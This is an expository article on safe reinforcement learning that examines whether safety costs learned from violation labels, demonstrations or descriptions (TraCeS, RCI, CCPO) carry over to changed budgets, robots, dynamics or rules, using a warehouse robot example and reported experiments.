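# Whether learned safety costs in reinforcement learning generalise to unseen constraints

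## What a learned safety cost is and what makes a constraint unseen

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated body, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how much a state or step counts against a safety constraint. In the standard problem, a designer specifies the cost beforehand. Newer work instead learns the cost from evidence, such as a person's judgements of past behaviour. The question is whether a learned cost still works when the constraint differs from the one behind the evidence.

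Suppose that after each run of a warehouse delivery robot, a supervisor marks the run only as acceptable or unacceptable. The supervisor's rule, which the robot's software never receives, allows at most 20 seconds per run in the pedestrian lane. A model learns a cost from several thousand of these marks, and the robot trains against that cost until nearly all its runs pass. Then the site manager cuts the limit to 10 seconds. Two different learned costs could match every mark the supervisor made. One increases with every second in the lane, so it needs only a small adjustment for the new limit. The other penalises only what happens around the twentieth second, so it gives no signal at the tenth.

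### Reward, cost and budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next (the dynamics), a reward $R(s,a)$, a cost $C(s,a) \ge 0$, and a budget $b$, the largest total cost the constraint allows. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

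$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

Eitan Altman developed the theory of constrained Markov decision processes in a book about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's 2019 paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed these processes as the common formalism for safe exploration with neural networks.

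The constraint limits the average cost over runs. A policy that stays out of the pedestrian lane on half its runs and spends 40 seconds there on the other half meets a budget of 20 (ignoring the discount), though the supervisor would reject half the runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "hard constraint" for a budget equal to the lowest cost any trajectory can have, normally zero, so that a low-cost run cannot offset a high-cost one.

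Most algorithms solve the problem by putting a price on cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, a well-paid car may find reckless driving worthwhile. In constrained reinforcement learning the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm moves the fine until the car meets it. The fine is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in

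$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t) - b\Big)\Big].$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $R - \lambda C$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) adjusts $\lambda$ after each episode by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \alpha(C_{\text{ep}} - b))$, where $C_{\text{ep}}$ is the episode's cost, $b$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. With a budget of 20 and $\alpha = 0.05$, an episode with a cost of 26 raises $\lambda$ by 0.3, and one with a cost of 16 lowers it by 0.2.

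*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) works out this Lagrangian approach for problems with countably many states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, the Lagrangian dual problem has the same optimal value as the original. The result holds only approximately for policies with a limited number of parameters, and it does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the solution.

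The right penalty weight depends on the reward and the cost limit, so a weight learned on one task may not suit another. Liu and colleagues give a small example. The shortest path to a goal runs through a certain state and earns 10, the next shortest avoids the state and earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. An observer could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the detour earned only 8, an agent with the constraint would still avoid the state, but an agent with the penalty would walk through it, because 10 minus 1.5 is more than 8. A new task should therefore reuse the cost and its limit, and the new training run should find its own penalty weight.

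Ray and colleagues conjectured that such transfer should be easier for constraints than for rewards. They argued that a reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads, whereas a cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building. This argument holds for a learned cost only if that cost is correct in the relevant respect.

### Why costs are learned, and from what

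Hand-written costs are hard to get right. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car leaving its lane. Time off-lane is easy to measure, but the same deviation may be fine at low speed around a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so the form of the cost and the tolerance both depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues similarly note that the gap between cars in a highway merge should shrink in slow, dense traffic and grow in bad weather. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem, since a badly designed cost makes an agent as unsafe as a badly designed reward. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs.

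The evidence comes in three forms, and each leaves something different undetermined.

*Violation labels* are yes-or-no judgements that a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in a run), or its first part, has broken the constraint. They come from the warehouse supervisor, or from the people or monitors that Low and colleagues have in mind, who don't see numerical values for the cost or the budget. If the first 20 steps of a run pass and the first 40 fail, the violation happened somewhere from step 21 to step 40, but the labels don't show where, so the model has to infer which steps to assign a cost to. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses much the same kind of label, which it calls "trajectory-level stop-feedback", and describes it as the kind of supervision that deployments of physical AI produce.

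*Safe demonstrations* are trajectories from an expert who respects the constraint. In the setting Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, the learner observes the rewards but neither the constraints nor the costs. If a rewarding shortcut was available and the expert never took it, the learner can infer that something probably forbids it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses expert demonstrations in this way. The weakness of this approach is that many constraints fit the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues draw three different forbidden regions that explain one expert path equally well. The common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, but this preference is an assumption about constraints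 in general and is not derived from the data.

*Descriptions* state the constraint in words or show it in a picture. *AnySafe* (2025) builds a safety filter, a component that overrides a robot's action when it might lead to failure, and lets the user specify the failure with an image at run time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a sentence instead. Unlike a label or a demonstration, a description arrives after training and selects one of the constraints the model can already express, so it works only if earlier training linked descriptions to the right states.

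### A cost representation is not a budget-adaptive policy

Whatever the evidence, the trained model computes its cost from an internal vector or function, called its *cost representation*. In the system of Girstl and colleagues, a network turns each state and action into a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and the cost is a weighted sum of them, $w_c \cdot \phi(s,a)$. When obstacles move, the system can relearn only the weights $w_c$, but it needs fresh observations of the new cost, and the features must still contain what the new cost depends on. Low and colleagues use a running summary of the trajectory, which the network updates at every step. *GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compresses states into a low-dimensional space, on the assumption that states and actions which land on the same point are about equally safe. This reduces the data needed, but a later constraint cannot separate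 two states that the compression has merged.

Adapting to changing budgets is a separate ability from recognising what is costly. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and rules out actions that would leave an insufficient budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters or reweights a trained policy's actions by comparing the remaining budget with an estimate of future cost. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to adapt to new cost limits at deployment without retraining. In these methods, the limit changes but the cost function stays fixed. Such a policy could handle every budget from 0 to 100 seconds in the pedestrian lane without containing any information on how to recognise a pedestrian lane, because the cost signal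 identifies the lane. Conversely, a model may have an excellent cost representation while the policy trained on it suits only one budget. Retraining the policy on the same cost then solves the problem.

With violation labels, the cost and the budget are harder to separate, because the labels depend on the old budget. If the supervisor accepts a run exactly when its total cost is at most $b$, doubling every cost and doubling $b$ leaves every label the same, so the labels do not determine the unit of cost. A *surrogate cost*, the learned per-step cost that stands in for the unknown true one, therefore has no fixed conversion to seconds in a lane. Low and colleagues state that their learned values are surrogates for control and do not recover the hidden costs. A warehouse manager who wants a limit of 10 seconds instead of 20 therefore cannot simply halve the budget in the software.

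### Five kinds of unseen constraint

An *unseen constraint* is one that differs from the training constraints in a specified way. The difference has to be specified because the literature uses "unseen" for at least five different changes.

| What changes | Warehouse example | What the learned cost must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 seconds in the pedestrian lane in place of 20 | A graded cost, in units someone can relate to the new limit |
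| Agent or task | A four-legged robot, or a new delivery point | A cost that does not rest on the old robot's sensors or the old route |
| Dynamics | The same robot on a wet floor, where it needs longer to stop | A separation of forbidden places from places where stopping comes too late |
| Forbidden region of a familiar kind | The site repaints the lane along another wall | Recognition of the lane by its markings, wherever it lies |
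| Rule | The robot must sound its horn before it crosses the lane | A condition that nothing in the old labels expressed |

*CORMA* (2026) uses "unseen" for the first kind, new combinations of several budgets. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the second, and transfers learned constraints to agents with different bodies or rewards. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* limits the term to unseen instances within the constraint families it evaluates, such as a familiar grasping instruction with a new colour in it, which belongs to the fourth kind. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes furthest, testing agents on new CMDPs where reward, cost and dynamics may all differ. Its agent's weights stay fixed at test time, but it receives costs from the new task as it acts. An agent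 that must obey a new limit or sentence *zero-shot* has much less help, because it gets neither further training on the new case nor a cost signal from it.

Success on one kind of change is weak evidence of success on the others, because each leaves a different part of the old situation in place. A new budget doesn't move the forbidden region, so a cost that has memorised the lane's coordinates will still work. The same cost will also work for a new robot in the same building, provided the robot reports its position in the same way, but it will fail if the lane moves. A common test for a new agent is to train it against a *frozen cost*, one that no longer updates. If that works, the cost does not depend on the old body, though it may still depend on the old floor plan.

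A change in dynamics can make a policy unsafe even when the constraint stays the same. On a wet floor the forbidden places do not move, but the robot must brake earlier, so it may slide into the forbidden lane even if the learned cost correctly penalises being there. Costs learned from safe demonstrations have a further difficulty, because an expert avoids both the forbidden states and the states from which it could no longer avoid them. Control theorists call this larger set the backward reachable tube, and Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it varies with the dynamics. A new robot usually has different dynamics, so an experiment that swaps the robot may be testing two changes at once.

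A new rule is the most demanding case, partly because the learned cost may be unable to express it. Anwar and colleagues learn Markovian constraints, which depend only on the current state and action. Such a constraint cannot express "sound the horn before crossing", which depends on earlier events, unless the state records whether the horn has sounded. Liu and colleagues note that a cost defined on whole trajectories is more expressive, because it need not break down into a sum over steps. Even a model that can express the new rule needs some evidence of it. A description can supply that evidence if the model can interpret a sentence or image unlike those in its training. Coping with a lane in a new place does not show that the model can do this, because its training was already about the lane.

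### Constraint meaning and trajectory regularity

The distinction between constraint meaning and trajectory regularity underlies all five changes. The *constraint meaning* is the condition that decides whether a trajectory violates the rule, both in the training environments and in others. A *trajectory regularity* is a feature that correlates with violation in the training data but is not what makes a trajectory a violation. Suppose the pedestrian lane runs past the warehouse's north door and nowhere else. The runs the supervisor rejects are then the ones that linger near that door, so a model that assigns cost to being near the door may fit the labels as well as one that assigns cost to time in the lane. A red wall that always stands beside lava in the training maps creates the same ambiguity.

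When the lane and the north door coincide in training, the labels give a model no reason to penalise the lane rather than the door. Low and colleagues say their method gives the most blame to steps "disproportionately associated with rejected trajectories", and little to steps that are also common in accepted ones. That is a sensible way to find the faulty part of a run, but it would blame steps near the door as readily as steps in the lane. More labels from the same building would not help. Changing the budget would not help either, because a robot that keeps away from the door also keeps out of the lane, and so meets a limit of 10 seconds for the wrong reason. The two models behave differently only when the lane and the door are in different places. For instance, if the site repaints the lane along the south wall, a robot that learned to avoid the north door will still go out of its way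 to avoid it.

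## Learning per-step costs from one verdict per trajectory: TraCeS and RCI

A learning algorithm adjusts a robot's behaviour step by step, so it works best with a cost for every step, but the warehouse supervisor gives only one verdict for a whole run. Working out which steps led to that verdict is called temporal credit assignment. Any errors in it end up in the learned cost and would affect a later constraint that reuses that cost.

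Learning from such thin evidence is possible in principle. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, gave an efficient algorithm for an agent that receives a single good-or-bad label at the end of each episode, on the assumption that a formula with unknown parameters generates the labels. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, then worked out the price of labelling so rarely. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, label each one, and measure regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. With yes-or-no labels, their bound on regret contains the factor

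$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can have, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. If $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per episode and 2.7 with ten.

This is because they model the chance of a "yes" as an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward. Over a long segment, that total can lie far out on the flat part of the curve, where good and bad actions produce the same label almost every time. When the agent instead receives the sum of rewards for each segment, extra segments hardly help, so the difficulty comes mainly from reducing a total to one bit, and much less from the delay. A supervisor with a sharp limit doesn't label in quite this way, so the numbers don't apply directly, but reducing a total to one bit is still a problem.

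### How TraCeS turns verdicts into costs

Low and colleagues presented TraCeS at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It learns from labelled prefixes, where a prefix is the first part of a run or the whole run. The method assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so if a prefix has broken the constraint, every longer prefix of the same run has too. Low and colleagues give crashing, entering a forbidden region and exceeding a cumulative budget as examples. A limit on average speed would not fit, because a robot that starts too fast can bring its average down again.

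Under this assumption, the probability that a run is still acceptable can only fall as the run continues. TraCeS writes the probability for a run of $T$ steps as a product with one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation in the run}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat P_t^{\Delta}, \qquad \hat P_t^{\Delta} = \frac{\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t)}{\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t-1)} .$$

A factor close to 1 means the step barely changed the chance that the run is still acceptable, even if that chance was already low. A factor of 0.5 means the step halved that chance.

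Two networks produce the factors. The first, a recurrent network, takes the current state and action together with a summary vector $h_t$ of the run so far, and outputs an updated summary $h_{t+1}$. The summary has a hidden dimension of four in the reported settings. The second network compares the summaries before and after the step and outputs a log-normal distribution. TraCeS draws a positive number from that distribution and uses it as $-\log \hat P_t^{\Delta}$, which keeps every factor between 0 and 1. It also uses the spread of the distribution to select the runs with the most uncertain total cost for labelling.

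Training uses the binary cross-entropy loss. If $\hat p$ is the product of the factors up to a labelled point, the loss is $-\log \hat p$ for an accepted prefix and $-\log(1-\hat p)$ for a rejected one. Training on an accepted run pushes all its factors towards 1. For a rejected run, one low factor is enough to make the loss small, and because the loss depends only on the product, it is the same whichever step has the low factor. Accepted runs help locate the unsafe step, because a low factor on a step that also occurs in them would increase their loss.

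Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form that constrained reinforcement learning needs. The surrogate cost of a step is

$$\tilde C_t = -\log \hat P_t^{\Delta}.$$

For example, if a run has three steps with factors 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, their product is 0.485, so the run is slightly more likely than not to have broken the rule. The surrogate costs are 0.010, 0.693 and 0.020, and the middle step accounts for about 96 per cent of the total.

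The designer sets the budget by choosing $d$, the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues set $d$ to 0.9, which gives a surrogate budget of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. The run above has a cost almost seven times that.

One more step connects this budget to the share of acceptable runs. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

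$$\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p_\tau] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde C_t\Big].$$

A policy whose average surrogate cost is at most $-\log d$ therefore has an average predicted acceptance probability of at least $d$. The converse is false. Suppose $d = 0.9$, and 95 per cent of a policy's runs have a predicted acceptance probability of 1 while the rest have 0.1. The average probability is 0.955, which is above 0.9, but the average surrogate cost is 0.115, which exceeds the budget of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

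Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides by the variance of the scores divided by $2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible score. They cap the cost of a single step at 7 for numerical stability, so $\epsilon$ can be as low as $e^{-7T}$, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose for long runs. A loose bound only overstates the gap, but the gap itself can make the constraint much stricter than $d$ suggests. If every rejected run costs 7 and every accepted run costs nothing, the constraint allows only about 1.5 per cent of runs to be rejected, although $d = 0.9$ nominally allows 10 per cent. The constraint applies to *predicted* acceptance, so it is only as good as the estimator on the runs that the current policy produces. TraCeS therefore keeps collecting labels and retraining the estimator as the policy changes.

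### Twelve tasks with a hidden limit of 25

The experiments use twelve simulated tasks. In four, a legged body has to move forward quickly under a speed limit. In another four, a point or a car circles inside boundaries, and in the last four, an agent runs down an avenue between safety boundaries. Each step has a true cost of 0 or 1 and a run may total at most 25, but TraCeS is not given the costs or this limit.

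The table compares it with three other methods. PPO-Lagrangian is a standard constrained algorithm that is given the true cost and limit. RLSF, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), learns the cost from labels but is given the limit. The cost-threshold baseline (C-T) is a simple network without memory that estimates both the cost and the limit. Each entry gives the average true cost, then the average reward, then the number of labelled runs if the method uses them.

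| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | C-T | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 23.5; 18.3 | 33.8; 14.3; 7,479 | 28.2; 18.0; 12,000 | 11.3; 17.4; 4,005 |
| Hopper | 29.1; 1,046 | 20.4; 1,578; 6,690 | 284.2; 1,620; 6,000 | 17.1; 1,611; 2,993 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1; 3,008 | 0.5; 2,469; 4,349 | 99.7; 2,624; 6,000 | 22.4; 2,373; 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 10.3; 2,682 | 0.3; 2,798; 15,227 | 16.7; 2,491; 6,000 | 24.1; 2,211; 5,735 |

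TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks. C-T exceeded the limit on seven, and even PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on five, which Low and colleagues attribute to the known tendency of such methods to oscillate around the boundary. Staying below the limit reduced TraCeS's reward, which was 21 per cent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on HalfCheetah, 18 per cent lower on Walker2d and 13 per cent lower on Ant, another of the speed-limit tasks. RLSF had higher reward and far lower cost than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, though on Walker2d it used almost three times as many labelled runs.

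Many individual runs could also exceed the limit of 25 even though the average cost is 24.1. The benchmark results give average costs but not the share of acceptable runs, which $d$ is supposed to control.

The main results rely on more than one verdict per run. In the speed and circle tasks the estimator receives a label every 20 steps, so a labelled run of 1,000 steps has 50 verdicts. In the avenue tasks it receives one every 5 steps. The estimator is also pretrained on an existing dataset, which the label counts don't include. Pretraining is not essential, though. When Low and colleagues repeated four tasks with a randomly initialised estimator, costs stayed under 25 and rewards were somewhat lower.

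A separate test is closer to the warehouse supervisor's situation because each of the 5,000 runs gets a single label at the end. The average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, so two of the four tasks ended above the limit. This is roughly what one would expect from the analysis by Du and colleagues. However, sparser labels don't always increase the cost. With 1,000 labelled runs, labelling every 100 steps instead of every 20 raised the cost on Walker2d from 22.6 to 28.0 but lowered it on Ant from 16.3 to 14.0.

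Low and colleagues describe the method as robust when up to 10 per cent of labels are wrong. Their results support this on three of the four tasks they tested. On Hopper, however, the average cost was already 33.9 with 5 per cent wrong labels, and it reached 49.0 with 20 per cent.

TraCeS also reports a small study with a human annotator, who watched HalfCheetah and labelled a run as a violation if the body fell over within 150 steps. The environment's reward was switched off, so the policy learned from these labels alone. After 100 labelled runs for each of three training repetitions, 66.7 per cent of TraCeS's evaluation runs passed, against 50.0 per cent for RLSF and 33.3 per cent for C-T. With 30 evaluation runs per method, the lead over RLSF is five runs. The study shows that the method can work with a person's labels, but falling over is a single visible event. It doesn't show how people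 would label a rule that depends on an accumulated total.

The paper lists three limitations. The method aims at eventual compliance, so early training runs can be unsafe. A person or monitor has to supply the labels. The labelling rule must also stay reasonably consistent during training, and Low and colleagues expect that the method may need recalibration if operators become stricter over time.

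### How the old limit gets into the cost

A stricter operator is a simple case of an unseen constraint, so it matters what the estimator has learned about the old constraint. Low and colleagues report that the average surrogate cost on steps with a true cost of zero is generally well below the average over the whole run, so the estimator does not spread cost evenly across the run. The surrogate cost is also well above the run's average in five-step windows around the moment when the true total cost crosses 25.

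That second result counts in favour of TraCeS if the aim is to find out when a run went wrong. But it suggests a problem for reuse under another limit, because the warehouse cost that gives no signal at the tenth second has the same shape. The labels produce that shape. In a 30-second stay in the lane, the supervisor would accept everything up to the nineteenth second, so the factors up to that point must multiply to something close to 1. The large drop has to come around the twentieth second, after which the product is already close to zero and the remaining seconds need no further drop.

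The summary vector $h_t$ may contain more than can be seen from the cost. To place the drop at the right moment, it has to track something like the time already spent in the lane, and that running total would be useful under any limit. If the vector does contain it, retraining only the second network on a few labels from the new limit might be enough to adapt the cost, but nobody has reported that experiment for TraCeS. Because the surrogate depends on the history as well as the current state and action, Low and colleagues also feed $h_t$ to the policy and to the network that predicts future cost. Anyone training a new policy against a frozen TraCeS cost therefore has to run the old recurrent network alongside it.

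Binary labels make cost and limit hard to separate in other methods too. C-T predicts acceptance from the difference between an estimated limit and an estimated total cost. Low and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to both leaves every prediction unchanged. For runs of 500 steps, adding 0.01 to the cost of each step would cancel out adding 5 to the limit. Labels on prefixes of different lengths reduce this ambiguity, since a constant increase per step adds less to the total for a short prefix, but the increase can't be detected from the final verdicts alone.

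TraCeS avoids estimating a limit by fixing the surrogate budget at $-\log d$, so the old limit of 25 is contained entirely in the learned cost. Changing $d$ changes how often the policy must obey that limit but leaves the limit at 25. With $d = 0.5$, the policy may exceed 25 on half its runs, which is different from obeying a higher limit on nearly all of them. When Low and colleagues lowered $d$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the average cost on Hopper rose from 18.0 to 49.1, but the policy had not adapted to a limit of 50. Similarly, $d = 0.99$ requires near-certain compliance with the limit of 25, not compliance with a limit of 10. On Ant, the average cost was higher at $d = 0.99$ than at $d = 0.9$ (20.4 against 16.3).

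The paper also includes an experiment with a true limit of 50. It gives TraCeS 5,000 runs newly labelled accept or reject under that limit, so the estimator learns the new boundary from new evidence. Average costs stayed below 50 on all four tasks, though only just on CarRun, at 49.9. This is good evidence that the procedure works for more than one limit, but the experiment did not reuse a cost learned at 25, so it doesn't show whether one would work at 50. The higher limit also did not reliably increase reward, which was higher than at 25 on CarRun but lower on Ant, Hopper and AntRun.

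The published code has the same structure. Low and colleagues train an estimator for each task before training its policy, which fits their description of the credits as "control-relevant safety surrogates".

RLSF in effect copies a segment's label to all its states. Chirra and colleagues prove that its learned cost therefore marks a safe state as unsafe whenever that state occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. TraCeS compares whole histories, and no such simple formula describes its errors, but it too has only the labels as evidence of what is unsafe.

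### RCI: redistributing a stop signal

TraCeS can collect new labels as the policy changes, but often only a fixed archive of past runs is available. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, from August 2026, addresses that case with a method called RCI. It learns from stop-feedback, in which an evaluator ends a run at the first unsafe step, so the archive contains nothing after that point. A stopped run has a total cost of 1, and any other run has a total cost of 0. Unlike a verdict on the whole run, the stop shows when the violation happened, but it doesn't show which earlier steps led to it.

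Human supervisors may stop an agent before its first unsafe step. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who becomes more likely to stop the agent as its expected future danger grows. They asked 100 volunteers when they would interrupt an agent in recorded episodes. In three of the four episodes they plotted, the volunteers' typical stopping time was close to the model's for at least one setting of how far ahead the supervisor looks. Such a stop depends on what the supervisor expects the agent to do next, so it would come at a different point for an agent that brakes better.

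RCI borrows its main idea from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, which redistributes a delayed reward over the steps that contributed to it. A recurrent network $\hat C$ learns to predict a run's total cost from the steps so far. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C(\tau_{0:t}) - \hat C(\tau_{0:t-1}).$$

At the last step $T$, RCI adds a correction $C(\tau) - \hat C(\tau_{0:T})$, where $C(\tau)$ is the run's true label. Suppose a car's run ends with a stop at the fourth step, and the predictions along the way are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The first three steps have costs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. The fourth has a cost of 0.30 plus a correction of 0.10, so the total equals the true label of 1. If the prediction falls because the car drops back from traffic, the step has a negative cost, which TraCeS does not allow.

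The correction makes the redistributed costs in each run add up to its label, however inaccurate the network is. Any policy therefore has the same expected total cost before and after redistribution, so the same policies meet the budget. Since the rewards have not changed either, the same policy is best, and the Lagrangian is identical for every penalty weight $\lambda$.

That generality limits what the theorem can prove about credit. The theorem holds even for a network that always predicts 0, in which case the correction puts the whole cost on the final step, as in the original label. It also holds for a network whose prediction jumps whenever the car passes a certain road sign. Arjona-Medina and colleagues similarly note that a poor redistribution of rewards keeps the optimal policies, but a good one makes learning considerably faster. The hoped-for benefit of RCI is likewise practical,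 since a network that estimates future cost has more to learn from when the signal is spread over a run than when it is a single 1 at the end.

Another gap in the proof is that it uses undiscounted sums, while RCI defines its problem with a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.61, so the equivalence is exact only without discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this problem in their learning algorithms by assuming a discount factor of 1.

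The experiments use two simulated tasks. In the highway task, a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the manipulation task, a robot arm reaches for a target and must keep its tip out of a spherical hazard region. Each archive has 5,000 runs, generated by policies trained on the task without regard to safety. All methods train with the same offline algorithm, which keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. The baselines for RCI use no safety cost, the unprocessed stop signal, or a classifier that scores how typical a step is of unsafe runs.

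RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two settings. On the highway, its average reward did not differ significantly from that of the policy trained without safety costs ($p = 0.35$), but with only five training repetitions, the test could easily miss a moderate drop in reward. Each method's figures come from the trained policy with the fewest violations out of several, so they show what the methods can achieve with good model selection.

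The label-noise tests either shifted each stop by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of a random 20 per cent of runs. Both kinds of noise affected RCI's violation rate less than those of the stop-signal and classifier baselines. The shifted stops roughly simulate a supervisor who reacts early or late, but the shifts were symmetric, and human timing errors may well tend in one direction, as the model of Poletti and colleagues would predict.

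In RCI's cost maps of the highway, the cost rises gradually as the car approaches traffic. Unlike the cost TraCeS learns, it gives an early warning and has no sharp peak at the boundary. But it is based on a forecast. RCI assigns a high cost to a close approach because similar runs in the archive often ended in a stop. The same approach might be harmless with a more skilful driver or better brakes. The paper acknowledges that the mechanism captures "statistical, not causal, associations" and identifies risky situations more than hazardous actions.

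### A changed constraint lies outside the proof

RCI's theorem compares two ways of spreading the *same* labels over a run, so it does not cover a constraint that would change the labels. Even under the old constraint, a frozen cost can't be corrected on a new policy's unlabelled runs, because the correction requires each run's true label. Without the correction, the predicted costs are no longer guaranteed to add up to the right total.

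*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* does vary the budget without retraining the cost model. Under a tight budget, the car keeps large distances and leaves the highway, and under a medium one it keeps driving while respecting the distance rule. But a run's labelled cost is 0 or 1, so the budget, like $d$ in TraCeS, only changes how often the car may break the existing rule. The distance threshold stays at 0.2 units.

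If the unsafe distance doubles to 0.4 units, the redistributed costs should sum to 1 for a run in which the car came within 0.3 units and continued safely. They sum to 0, because the run was labelled 0 under the old rule. The gradual rise in cost near traffic might still steer a policy in the right direction, since similar positions preceded stops in other runs, but no experiment has tested this. If the distance is instead reduced to 0.1 units, relabelling the old data is not enough. The evaluator ended each run when the car first came within 0.2 units, so most of those runs lack the steps needed to tell whether it would have come within 0.1.

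## Changing the numerical limit: CCPO, constrained decision transformers and CORMA

A new limit is the mildest of the five changes. In the experiments below, a simulator supplies the true cost of every step, so the problem of labels that hide both cost and limit does not arise. Only the limit changes, and the policy has to generalise to it. Standard Lagrangian training tunes a policy to one limit, so a warehouse manager who cut the lane limit from 20 seconds to 10 would have to retrain the robot.

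### CCPO: estimating values for budgets nobody tried

Two simple methods avoid retraining when the budget changes. One trains a single policy on a few budgets, with the budget as an extra input. The other trains a separate policy for each of a few budgets and mixes their actions. Given policies for budgets of 20 and 40, an equal mix seems reasonable for a budget of 30. For a budget of 10, the same formula extrapolates, weighting the first policy's action by 1.5 and the second's by −0.5.

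*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared both with a method called CCPO. CCPO gathers runs under a few budgets and learns how future reward and future cost depend on the budget. Its prediction for action $a$ in state $s$ under budget $b$ is

$$Q_f(s,a \mid b) = \psi_f(s,a)^{\top} z_f(b),$$

where $f$ stands for either reward or cost. The features $\psi_f$ describe the situation and the vector $z_f$ depends only on the budget. The theory assumes that each element of $z_f$ is roughly a polynomial in $b$. Suppose the predicted future cost of some action is 12 under a budget of 20, 21 under 40 and 28 under 60. A quadratic through these points gives 16.75 for a budget of 30, although no policy ever ran with that budget.

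CCPO then uses the predictions to train a single policy that takes the budget as input. For each budget, it solves a convex optimisation problem to find a penalty weight $\lambda$ and a temperature $\eta$. It multiplies the current probability of each action by $\exp((Q_r - \lambda Q_c)/\eta)$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and trains the policy to match them. CCPO can train the policy this way on budgets for which there are no runs. An "unseen" budget is therefore one under which no data was gathered, though the policy may have been trained on it.

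The experiments gathered runs at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested every multiple of five from 10 to 70. In the five tasks, a simulated ball, car, drone or ant either circles inside a safe region or runs between boundaries under a speed limit. On the ten unseen budgets, CCPO's average excess over the budget ranged from 0.3 to 3.3, depending on the task. Policies that simply took the budget as an extra input exceeded it by 3.5 to 22.9. Mixing gave erratic results: one version beat CCPO on an ant task, with an excess of 0.03, but exceeded the budget by 60.4 on a drone task.

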